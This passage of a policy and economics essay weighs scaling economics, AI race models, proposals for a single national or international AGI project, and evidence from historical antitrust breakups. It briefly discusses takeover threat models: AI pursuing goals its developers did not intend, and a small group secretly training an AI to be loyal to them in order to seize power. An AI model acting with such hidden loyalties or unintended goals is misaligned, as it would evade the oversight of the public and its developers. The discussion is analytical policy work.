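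Developers have little protection from rivals, yet they are investing more than ever, which poses a problem for Schumpeter's claim about protection. Perhaps investors are hoping for a future monopoly, as they did with the platforms. In that case Schumpeter was partly right, and a credible promise to keep AI competitive permanently might deter some investment. Or investors may expect a market big enough for several profitable firms. The spending figures fit both explanations.

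### One lab or four

The scaling law makes it possible to put a rough number on what competition costs. Suppose that a fixed amount of compute could either go to one laboratory or be split equally among four. With the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, each of the four would train a model whose loss is higher by a factor of

4^0.050 ≈ 1.07

or about 7 per cent. With the large-model exponent of 0.032, it would be about 4.5 per cent.

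To turn this into time, we can ask how long each small laboratory would need to reach the compute that the single one has today. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes

ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86 years

or a little over ten months. Epoch AI gives a range of four to six times a year for the growth, which makes the delay between nine and twelve months. The exponent has dropped out of this calculation, so the disagreement over its value does not affect the delay. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, where the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, ten months is worth about 12 points.

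This lag stays fixed as long as everybody's compute keeps growing at the same rate, but its length depends heavily on that rate. The total capacity of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the lag would be 18 months. At 1.5-fold, it would be almost three and a half years. The case for putting all the compute in one place therefore gets stronger as growth in compute slows.

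However, four laboratories can try four different ideas. Suppose each tests one risky idea a year with a 10 per cent chance of success, and that a success makes training four times as efficient for everyone, but a second success in the same year adds nothing. If the attempts are independent, the four laboratories have a 34 per cent chance of at least one success in a year.

A fourfold gain in efficiency is worth two doublings of compute, and two doublings is also exactly what each laboratory lost in the split. The four can expect to gain 0.69 doublings a year from their ideas, while the single laboratory can expect 0.2. They close the gap by about half a doubling a year and catch up after roughly four years. From then on they are ahead. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

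| Assumption | Expected time for the four to catch up |
|---|---|
| As above | about 4 years |
| A success makes training ten times as efficient | about 2.5 years |
| The four laboratories' results have a correlation of 0.8 | about 20 years |
| A quarter of the compute cuts each one's chance of success to 2.6 per cent | never |
| The single laboratory tests four independent ideas a year itself | never |
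| The laboratories keep their successes secret | never, for the average laboratory |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows how the answer depends on the period considered. The disadvantage of splitting the compute is immediate and the benefit builds up slowly, so anyone who thinks the next two years matter most should favour the single laboratory. Over a longer period, the answer depends on whether rivals think differently and whether they share what they find, and neither is safe to assume. Korinek and Vipra note that laboratories published their designs quite freely until ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and have since become much more secretive. If four laboratories split the compute and keep their findings secret, the disadvantage remains in full and the benefit is much smaller.

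The best argument for the single laboratory is that it could test four ideas itself, but LeCun's complaint about managers who get only the results they expect is a reason to doubt that it would do so.

### Renting, pooling and cheaper methods

A laboratory can train a large model without owning a data centre or having monopoly profits. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that outside investors have since provided for it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November 2026, also sets out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. So capital markets can provide much of the funding that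 Schumpeter thought could come only from a rich firm's own profits.

But lenders wanted guarantees from richer companies. Broadcom, which supplies the Google-designed chips, guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that lenders committed for them. Investors demanded 8.5 per cent interest on the part without a guarantee and 5.75 per cent on most of the rest, although part of the difference reflects who gets repaid first. Google gives similar support to the data-centre loans. Google and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes. Renting therefore lets more laboratories reach the frontier, but it makes them more dependent on the companies that already supply their compute.

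Several small organisations could instead pool their compute, as LeCun proposes with Project Tapestry. Pooling would let them train at the scale the power law requires without giving one company control. It would do less to increase variety, because partners who share one big training run still have to agree on one design.

Better methods and cheaper chips also lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. On that basis alone, Gemini Ultra's $130 million of compute would cost about $39 million three years later. Open-weight models, which trail the frontier, let a newcomer skip much of the work. But a leader can use the same chips and published methods with a much bigger budget, so these savings mostly help newcomers reach a level that the leaders have already passed.

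New methods can still matter more than extra compute. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at only 6 points a year. The long-run trend in training compute stayed at about fivefold growth a year during the faster rise. Reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, so the new method was partly a new way of using compute. It also came from one of the best-funded laboratories, as Schumpeter would have expected.

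Finally, even if frontier AI needs large projects, there could be more than a few of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the total could have equipped between six and ten laboratories of that size. Other users want chips too, but Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A new laboratory could therefore bid compute away from other uses without taking it all from its rivals. This weakens the four-laboratory example, which assumes a fixed budget.

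Newcomers have obtained the compute needed for frontier AI. SpaceXAI was probably fifth among the frontier laboratories in compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but by November 2026 it had the largest known AI data centre in the world. Its frontier project had to be enormous and still added to the number of competitors.

How many such projects can last depends on whether revenue keeps up with costs, a question Korinek and Vipra left open in 2024. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 grew by roughly 1,200 per cent from a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure expenses grew by 329 per cent. But one very successful company does not represent the whole industry, and some of Anthropic's growth may have come at rivals' expense. If industry revenue starts to grow more slowly than the cost of staying at the frontier, some of the present laboratories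 will have to merge or drop out, even if nobody tries to exclude them.

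## The case that fewer developers would be safer

Some people who worry about AI safety would be glad to see laboratories merge or drop out. They fear race dynamics, in which rival developers feel pressure to move faster and spend less on safety to avoid being overtaken. A sole developer would not face that pressure. Progress might be slower as a result, which some people who hold this view would consider a benefit.

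### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned this fear into a small mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

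A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But with n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

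s = μ / (e × n)

so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. A high μ makes the race safer, because when skill matters a great deal there is little to gain from skimping on precautions.

The model has two other versions, one in which each team knows its own skill and one in which everybody knows everybody's. With e at 1 and μ at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

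| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Making all skills public increases the risk of disaster because the leading team can see how close the next one is. When e is 1, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, so a team that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Extra teams increase the risk further by narrowing the average gap between the top two, which is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

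Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own skill and μ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. This is because only unskilled teams take risks in this version, and an unskilled team rarely beats four others.

In all three versions the most skilled team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions, so the teams gain nothing by giving up safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, but also reducing enmity between them, for example by sharing discoveries. When nobody knows any team's skill, the risk depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving either one reduces the risk equally.

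A sole developer is perfectly safe in the model only because it assumes that full precautions always work and that a developer without rivals has no other reason to cut corners, such as impatience or overconfidence. The model also leaves out discoveries that several teams might make but a single team might miss.

### Speed and risk in later models

Later models let developers choose how fast to go. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, a larger share of it goes to speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does. Consolidation improves welfare in some of the settings considered.

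This argument is compatible with the case for scale, in which splitting the compute slowed everyone down. Scale affects how much capability a laboratory gets from its compute, while rivalry affects how much of that compute it chooses to devote to getting ahead. A merged laboratory could go faster than its parts but would have less reason to, so we cannot tell from the race models alone whether its progress would be quicker or slower.

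In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much rivalry might affect the speed and risk of the "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories complete it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all kept to the pace that was best for them jointly, it would take 69 months, with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario as assumptions, so the comparison depends on their accuracy. In Gan's model, the slower pace requires a common rule, which three separate laboratories could follow without merging.

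In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given pace does not depend on how many there are. If each laboratory adds its own danger, each may race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Rivals might also restrain themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for all the leading AI developers to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking companies would do this without a government forcing them to. In their model, two companies watch each other and can change speed, or stop, at any time. Both race for ever if disaster is unlikely enough, and neither races at full speed for ever if it is likely enough. Between those two levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last.

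In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. This reverses the 2013 result, where ignorance was safest. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others. Because real laboratories can react, openness about capabilities probably helps more than that model implies.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which pairs of volunteers chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

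Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In the data from 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those ahead. This fits the idea that fear of being overtaken makes people reckless. But the researchers only looked for these patterns after the experiment, and every race had exactly two players, so the experiment cannot show whether five would have been worse.

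### Mistakes, theft and the value of a lead

Developers who all mean well may still disagree about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. Having more independent teams makes a breakthrough more likely, but for the same reason it also makes a terrible mistake more likely. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

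Each extra developer is also another target for people who want to steal a model. A thief who copies the parameters benefits from an enormous training run without paying for it. After the November 2026 congressional elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was already doing this to American companies (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). That is only a suspicion, but it explains why some people would prefer to have fewer laboratories to guard.

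A laboratory that is a year ahead of its rivals can stop for several months to study a worrying system and still be in front. On Epoch AI's growth figures, pooling the compute of four equal laboratories equals nine to twelve months of growth, so a merged project could pause for most of a year before a foreign rival gained anything from the delay. But the lead disappears if the rival can steal the model, so the argument for pausing depends on the argument from security.

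### Proposals for a single project

The best-known American version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and AI researcher. In 2024 he imagined the US government bringing the AI laboratories and the main cloud companies into a voluntary consortium under its direction, as Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* recounts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists four possible courses, including a "US National Project" in which the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide. Such a project would end the race between American companies and might well intensify the one with China. Another of the four courses is an international halt, which would leave no frontier developers.

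The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a much more detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (both 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He bases the project's design on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

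The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries important to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would vote according to their shares, and the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. The United States could therefore settle most questions alone, but major ones, such as whether to release a model's parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

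The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut down all the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of an encrypted copy of the model, so that no country could take the model for itself.

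MacAskill accepts that the plan's bigger training runs would speed up AI progress at first, in exchange for the ability to slow it down later, when AI may be improving itself very quickly. The plan would probably reduce the variety of frontier models, since anyone with a different idea for one would need the project's permission to train it.

In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he tentatively thinks such a project would be desirable, but has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. One reason is that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make companies solve the main safety problems. Intelsat's monopoly also did not last, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Domestic and regional satellite systems began to compete with it, followed by fibre-optic cables, and it was privatised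 in 2001.

By the autumn of 2026 some people wanted governments to own AI outright. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. Many readers thought this was a proposal for a bailout, so Ackerman explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the US president powers over private industry for national defence.

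Italy's Five Star Movement called for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from the influence of big technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that private Italian or European companies could also provide that protection. It adds that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted more government involvement without asking for nationalisation. Altman had gone a little further in March, saying it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though this did not seem very likely (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

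Nationalisation would not necessarily reduce the number of developers. Ackerman is mainly concerned with who owns the laboratories, and a government could seize five of them and leave them competing. Under Senator Sanders's plan, a public fund would hold half of each big AI company and pay dividends to Americans (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock*, 2026). The companies would remain separate, although a shareholder with half of each might be able to tell them all to slow down. Vikram Khanna, a columnist for *The Straits Times*, thinks the state should be a referee rather than the main player (*Who should own AI?*, 2026).

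### Hadshar and Davidson's analysis

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider the case for a single American project in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think it would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still race one another and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reasons to expose flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

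They are unsure how centralising would affect the race with China. Pooling compute could give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause development. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories or by trying to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also become bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they might find it very hard to stop it when that mattered most.

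It is also unclear whether centralising would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, and the government would probably help. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. If it grew large enough, its staff and buildings could offer more ways in than several smaller companies would. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is more likely to stop weaker attackers from stealing models than to stop China, which has the resources and would have a stronger motive than ever.

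They are more confident that one project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best systems widely or cheaply. It would also be closer to the government than any one company is now. At worst, a small group might use it to seize permanent control of the country, perhaps by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them. Rules could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but a powerful project could ignore such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

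Their best guess is that centralising would be harmful because of this concentration of power, but they stress they could easily be wrong. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10 per cent, lower than many people's estimates. Somebody who thinks it is 50 per cent might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it. They also say that how well a project is designed probably matters more than how many projects there are.

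They say very little about lost innovation. It gets one line in their list of things that might slow the United States down, and an appendix adds that competition might produce enough innovation to justify the cost of running several projects. MacAskill's later proposal only lists "reduced innovation" in a table of drawbacks. This is understandable, since these writers are mainly concerned with avoiding catastrophe, but it leaves the fullest discussions of a single project with hardly anything on creativity.

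### Running and defending a single project

A single project is likely to be less well run than the best of several. Suppose a laboratory's management is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. One project would score 50 on average, while the best of five independent laboratories would average 83. Research depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which results to trust and when to abandon a failing training run, so a badly run laboratory could waste a very large advantage in compute.

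A government could try to put the best of the five management teams in charge, but it would have to know in advance which one that was. Under competition, nobody has to know, because the weaker teams fail. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the most skilled team also wins, but it may have cut its precautions to stay ahead. The selection argument is therefore stronger for the speed of progress than for its safety. Incompetence is dangerous too, though, and MacAskill lists it as one way an international project could end in disaster.

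Foreign governments might not let a centralised project finish. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would act before such a project succeeded. The project might give the United States lasting dominance if it worked, and would endanger everyone if its builders lost control of the AI, so a rival would have reason to sabotage it either way. The rival could start with spies and insiders, move on to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Building the data centres deep underground to protect them could take three to five times as long.

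Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and hope that the threat alone will discourage any country from trying for a monopoly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that the standoff could become dangerously unstable. If laboratories become very good at keeping out spies and hackers, missiles will be the only threat left. Better security against theft could therefore make an open attack more likely, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single project because it would be easier to secure.

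Rivals could threaten to sabotage any country's bid for dominance, whether it used one laboratory or five, but one large project would make the intention more obvious. MacAskill's plan is meant to weaken the motive for sabotage by inviting China to join and by offering cheap access and equity to countries that stay out but agree not to train frontier models. China would still have to trust a project in which the United States held 52 per cent of the shares.

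## Invention after dominant firms were broken up or made to license patents

Nobody has merged the frontier AI laboratories into a single project, so nobody can measure how that would affect invention. But governments have several times done roughly the reverse, by splitting up a dominant company or making it license its patents, and economists have measured how invention changed afterwards. These companies made telephones, petrol and dyes, so the comparison with AI needs care, but the cases do test whether a dominant firm holds invention back.

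### Why theory leaves the question open

The replacement effect gives a secure monopolist less reason to invent, but competition can also discourage invention by shrinking the reward. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) includes both effects in one model.

Suppose two firms have equally good technology and each earns 10. If one of them invents something better, it will earn 30, so the invention is worth 20. Now suppose tougher competition cuts the profits of evenly matched firms to 2 each, while a clear leader would still earn 30. The invention is now worth 28, because it lets a firm escape the competition. A firm that has fallen behind earns nothing and can only hope to draw level. Drawing level was worth 10 before competition got tougher and is worth 2 afterwards. Tougher competition therefore makes close rivals invent more and laggards invent less.

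The overall effect depends on how many industries have evenly matched firms and how many have a clear leader, which itself depends on competition. When competition is mild, evenly matched firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay evenly matched and more competition stimulates invention. When it is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the others have little reason to catch up, so more competition discourages them further. Invention therefore rises at first as competition increases, then falls.

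Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, weighting each by how often later patents cited it, and treated an industry as more competitive if its profits were a smaller share of sales. Invention peaked where profits, after subtracting the cost of capital, were about 5 per cent of sales. That was close to the median, so many industries lay on each side of the peak.

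The evidence for this famous curve is not very strong. It assumes that one shape fits all 17 industries in the data. Using research spending instead of patents gave the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) found that, among American manufacturers, more competition went with slightly less invention. The theory can explain both results if American industries had more laggards than British ones, but then it gives little guidance about a market unless we know which side of the peak it is on, and we don't know that for frontier AI. The leading laboratories are close rivals, which in the model favours more competition. Low profits would normally mean that competition is already fierce, but a laboratory can also lose money because it is still building.

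### What a breakup adds

It is also hard to tell cause from effect. A company that invents something important may drive its rivals out of business, so an economist comparing industries could find dominance and invention together even if dominance reduced invention. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, events that change a market for reasons unrelated to how inventive it was about to become. A breakup is a good candidate because it happens on a known date and affects some technologies much more than others.

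The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. If patents rise by 30 per cent in the affected technologies after a breakup and by 10 per cent in the others, the estimated effect of the breakup is 20 percentage points. This assumes that patents in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is easier to believe if they did so for years beforehand. The method can also exaggerate the gain if engineers move from the unaffected technologies to the affected ones, because the estimate then includes both the patents lost in one group and those gained in the other.

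### Free patents in 1956

The Bell System, owned by AT&T, ran most of America's telephone network, made nearly all the equipment for it and owned Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing company. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied against this, and in January 1956 the government and AT&T settled without a breakup. Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, 1.3 per cent of those in force in the United States.

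Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared 4,533 of these patents with about 70,000 with other owners. They matched each Bell patent to others from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations by 1949. An inventor who built on a Bell patent had to cite it even with a free licence, so citations give a rough measure of follow-on invention.

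Until 1954 other companies cited both groups at the same rate. They then began to cite Bell's patents more, soon after Bell had offered to license them to settle the case. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over five years, follow-on invention rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 citations. It rose by 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but by only about 6 per cent among large, old companies. Bell had previously charged 1 to 6 per cent of the sales price, which does not sound prohibitive, but small companies may have found it hard to get a licence at all. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed independent semiconductor companies "to really get started".

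None of this happened in telecommunications, although 42 per cent of the patents had their main use there. Anyone could now copy Bell's telephone technology, but Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The published version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) again found a lasting increase in invention, but only outside telecommunications.

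The closest equivalent in AI would be a government forcing a developer to release its models' parameters. The 1956 evidence suggests this might help AI users in fields where the developer does not compete, but do little for direct rivals who depend on it for compute or access to customers. The effect would also depend on whether developers expected it, because a company that expects to have to give away its next invention may decide not to fund it. The 1956 decree gave away inventions that Bell had already made, and Bell was a regulated monopoly with fairly secure profits.

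### Bell's breakup in 1984

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the company was broken up. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms two years later. These firms had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines, and they could not make equipment themselves. AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance business and Bell Labs. The local companies soon bought more from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

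Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, used the patent office's classification to measure the breakup's effect on invention. They treated a technology as affected if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, and compared it with neighbouring technologies in which Bell had been less active. Patenting in the two groups grew in parallel from 1970 until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, the affected technologies had 19 per cent more patents a year than expected from the comparison group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 31 per cent. That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 per cent of all patents granted to American inventors.

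The increase came from other companies. Firms that had never patented before accounted for 37 per cent of it, and firms that already held patents in the same branch of technology accounted for about half. Many capable companies had therefore been waiting for a way into the market. If nobody else had known how to make a telephone exchange, a breakup would probably have achieved much less.

Many people at the time feared that the breakup would harm Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the breakup's effect by comparing Bell with a weighted mixture of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose combined patent record before 1982 resembled Bell's. Bell and its successors filed 107 (24 per cent) fewer patents a year than this mixture, but about 16 (37 per cent) more that ended up among the most cited tenth in their field. IBM is an awkward choice for the comparison, because the government dropped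 its suit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If the end of the suit encouraged IBM to patent more, the breakup reduced Bell's patenting by less than 24 per cent.

The loss of many minor patents and the gain of some important ones fit the idea that Bell had been protecting its existing business. A Bell engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they feared that people would telephone less if they might be recorded. In an article about the breakup, Schnitzer and Watzinger add that Finnish customers could buy mobile phones two years before Americans could, although Bell had developed much of the technology. In these examples, Bell's monopoly kept customers from getting technology that had already been invented. An official investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions they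 covered.

### Did inventors try more kinds of things?

Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the variety of inventions, because the number of patents could rise even if many companies were refining the same switch. They used the smallest categories in the patent classification. The group for telephone exchanges, for example, has one category for recording messages when a subscriber is out and another for automatic redialling. They counted a category as active in any year when someone filed at least one patent in it. After the breakup, the number of active categories in the affected technologies rose by 7.0 per cent relative to the others (interval 1.2 to 12.8). The rise was 8.9 per cent when they excluded Bell's own patents.

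Some of this increase would have happened even if inventors had become no more adventurous, because more patents fill more categories by chance. If 20 patents fall at random into 20 categories, an average of about 12.8 categories will contain at least one. With 24 patents the average is about 14.2, so a fifth more patents fills about a tenth more categories. The real categories are not equally popular, but a 7 per cent increase in active categories is roughly what one might expect from 19 per cent more patents. Society did get a wider range of inventions, which is valuable whatever the cause, but the count does not show that the typical inventor moved further from familiar areas.

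Two other measures bear more directly on that. The similarity in wording between new patents and those from the previous five years fell by 4.8 per cent, but the interval runs from a fall of 10.6 per cent to a rise of 1.1 per cent, so this could be chance. New patents cited Bell's patents about a quarter less often. That suggests inventors were moving away from Bell's approaches, though Bell was also producing fewer patents for them to cite.

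### Standard Oil in 1911

Because a single case could be a fluke, Watzinger and Schnitzer also examined the breakup of Standard Oil. The company had controlled the pipelines, and its contracts with the railways had kept other refiners' oil from reaching customers. A court ordered it split into 34 companies, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1911. From 1913, patents grew faster in oil-related technologies than in neighbouring ones, with an average gain of 14.9 per cent (interval 5.3 to 24.6).

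This result is weaker than the one for Bell because of how the researchers identified "oil-related" technologies. Early patent records are patchy, so the researchers counted a technology as affected if at least one of its patents from 1931 to 1940 had the word "oil" in its title or its owner's name. A technology that grew quickly after 1911 would have had more patents by the 1930s, so one of them was more likely to mention oil. The method may therefore have selected technologies because they had grown quickly, whether or not the breakup caused that growth. Cars were also becoming common at the time, and demand for petrol would have encouraged inventors with or without a breakup.

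### IG Farben in 1952

The American breakups were vertical, separating successive stages of one business. Germany's IG Farben, then the largest chemical company in the world, was split horizontally into several companies that did the same kind of work. A merger of the leading German chemical firms had created it in 1925, and it came to hold 5.8 per cent of all patents by German inventors. After the Second World War the Allies confiscated it because of its importance to the German war economy and because of its crimes, which included using forced labour and building a factory at Auschwitz. By 1952 they had divided it mainly into BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, whose main factories were in the French, British and American occupation zones respectively.

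Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 135 chemical technologies. He calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each, using shares of pre-war patents instead of sales. He did this first with IG Farben as a single company, then with its successors as separate ones. In synthetic plastics, where IG Farben held half the patents, the split lowered the index from 2,647 to 869. In many other technologies, the index barely changed. If dominance had held invention back, patents should have risen most where the index fell most.

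Poege estimates that a fall of 200 points in the index raised patenting by 77 per cent, or about 36 patents a year in each technology, compared with technologies where the index did not change. The estimate is about 60 per cent when patents by IG Farben's successors are excluded, so other German companies also patented much more.

Taking the 77 per cent literally would be a mistake, because Poege's formula uses the logarithm of the change in the index, which gives the first few points a large effect. The formula implies that a fall of only 10 points, which hardly anyone in the industry would notice, raises patenting by 28 per cent, while a fall of 1,000 points raises it by 109 per cent. A more cautious calculation leaves out how much IG Farben had invested in each technology, because the company may have picked the promising ones, and uses only how evenly the breakup divided its research.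 On that measure, technologies one standard deviation more exposed to the breakup had about 20 per cent more patents. This is probably the better figure, and it is close to the one for Bell.

The political motive for the breakup helps researchers, because it makes it less likely that the Allies were reacting to the state of invention in chemistry. Ederer (2021), in *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"*, admires the study but doubts this part of it, because the Allies were also attacking cartels, many of which IG Farben had led. Müller (2022), in *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy*, describes an American plan to create many more companies and shows that the Allied and German authorities were far from united. But the estimate depends less on the Allies' motives than on whether the borders of the occupation zones happened to divide the technologies that were about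 to flourish anyway, and there is no obvious reason why they should have.

Post-war Germany is a difficult setting for a natural experiment. The patent office was closed for more than two years, bombs had destroyed much of the housing, and the Allies had restricted parts of the plastics industry until 1951, just before the breakup took effect. Poege's result holds when he accounts for war damage, the dismantling of factories and the loss of the East, and when he leaves out plastics.

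IG Farben's competitors invented more after it was broken up. One possible explanation is that they could now reach customers, as Bell's competitors could. Poege tested this by separating companies that had worked on the same technologies as IG Farben from those that had sold the same products. When he considered both at once, working on the same technologies seemed to matter more. He interprets this to mean that IG Farben's three successors stepped up their research and other companies learned from it.

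Poege also has the best evidence on variety. He used a program that turns the text of each patent into a list of numbers, so that patents on similar subjects get similar lists. He then measured how spread out a technology was in a given year:

dispersion = average of (1 − similarity of each patent to the average patent)

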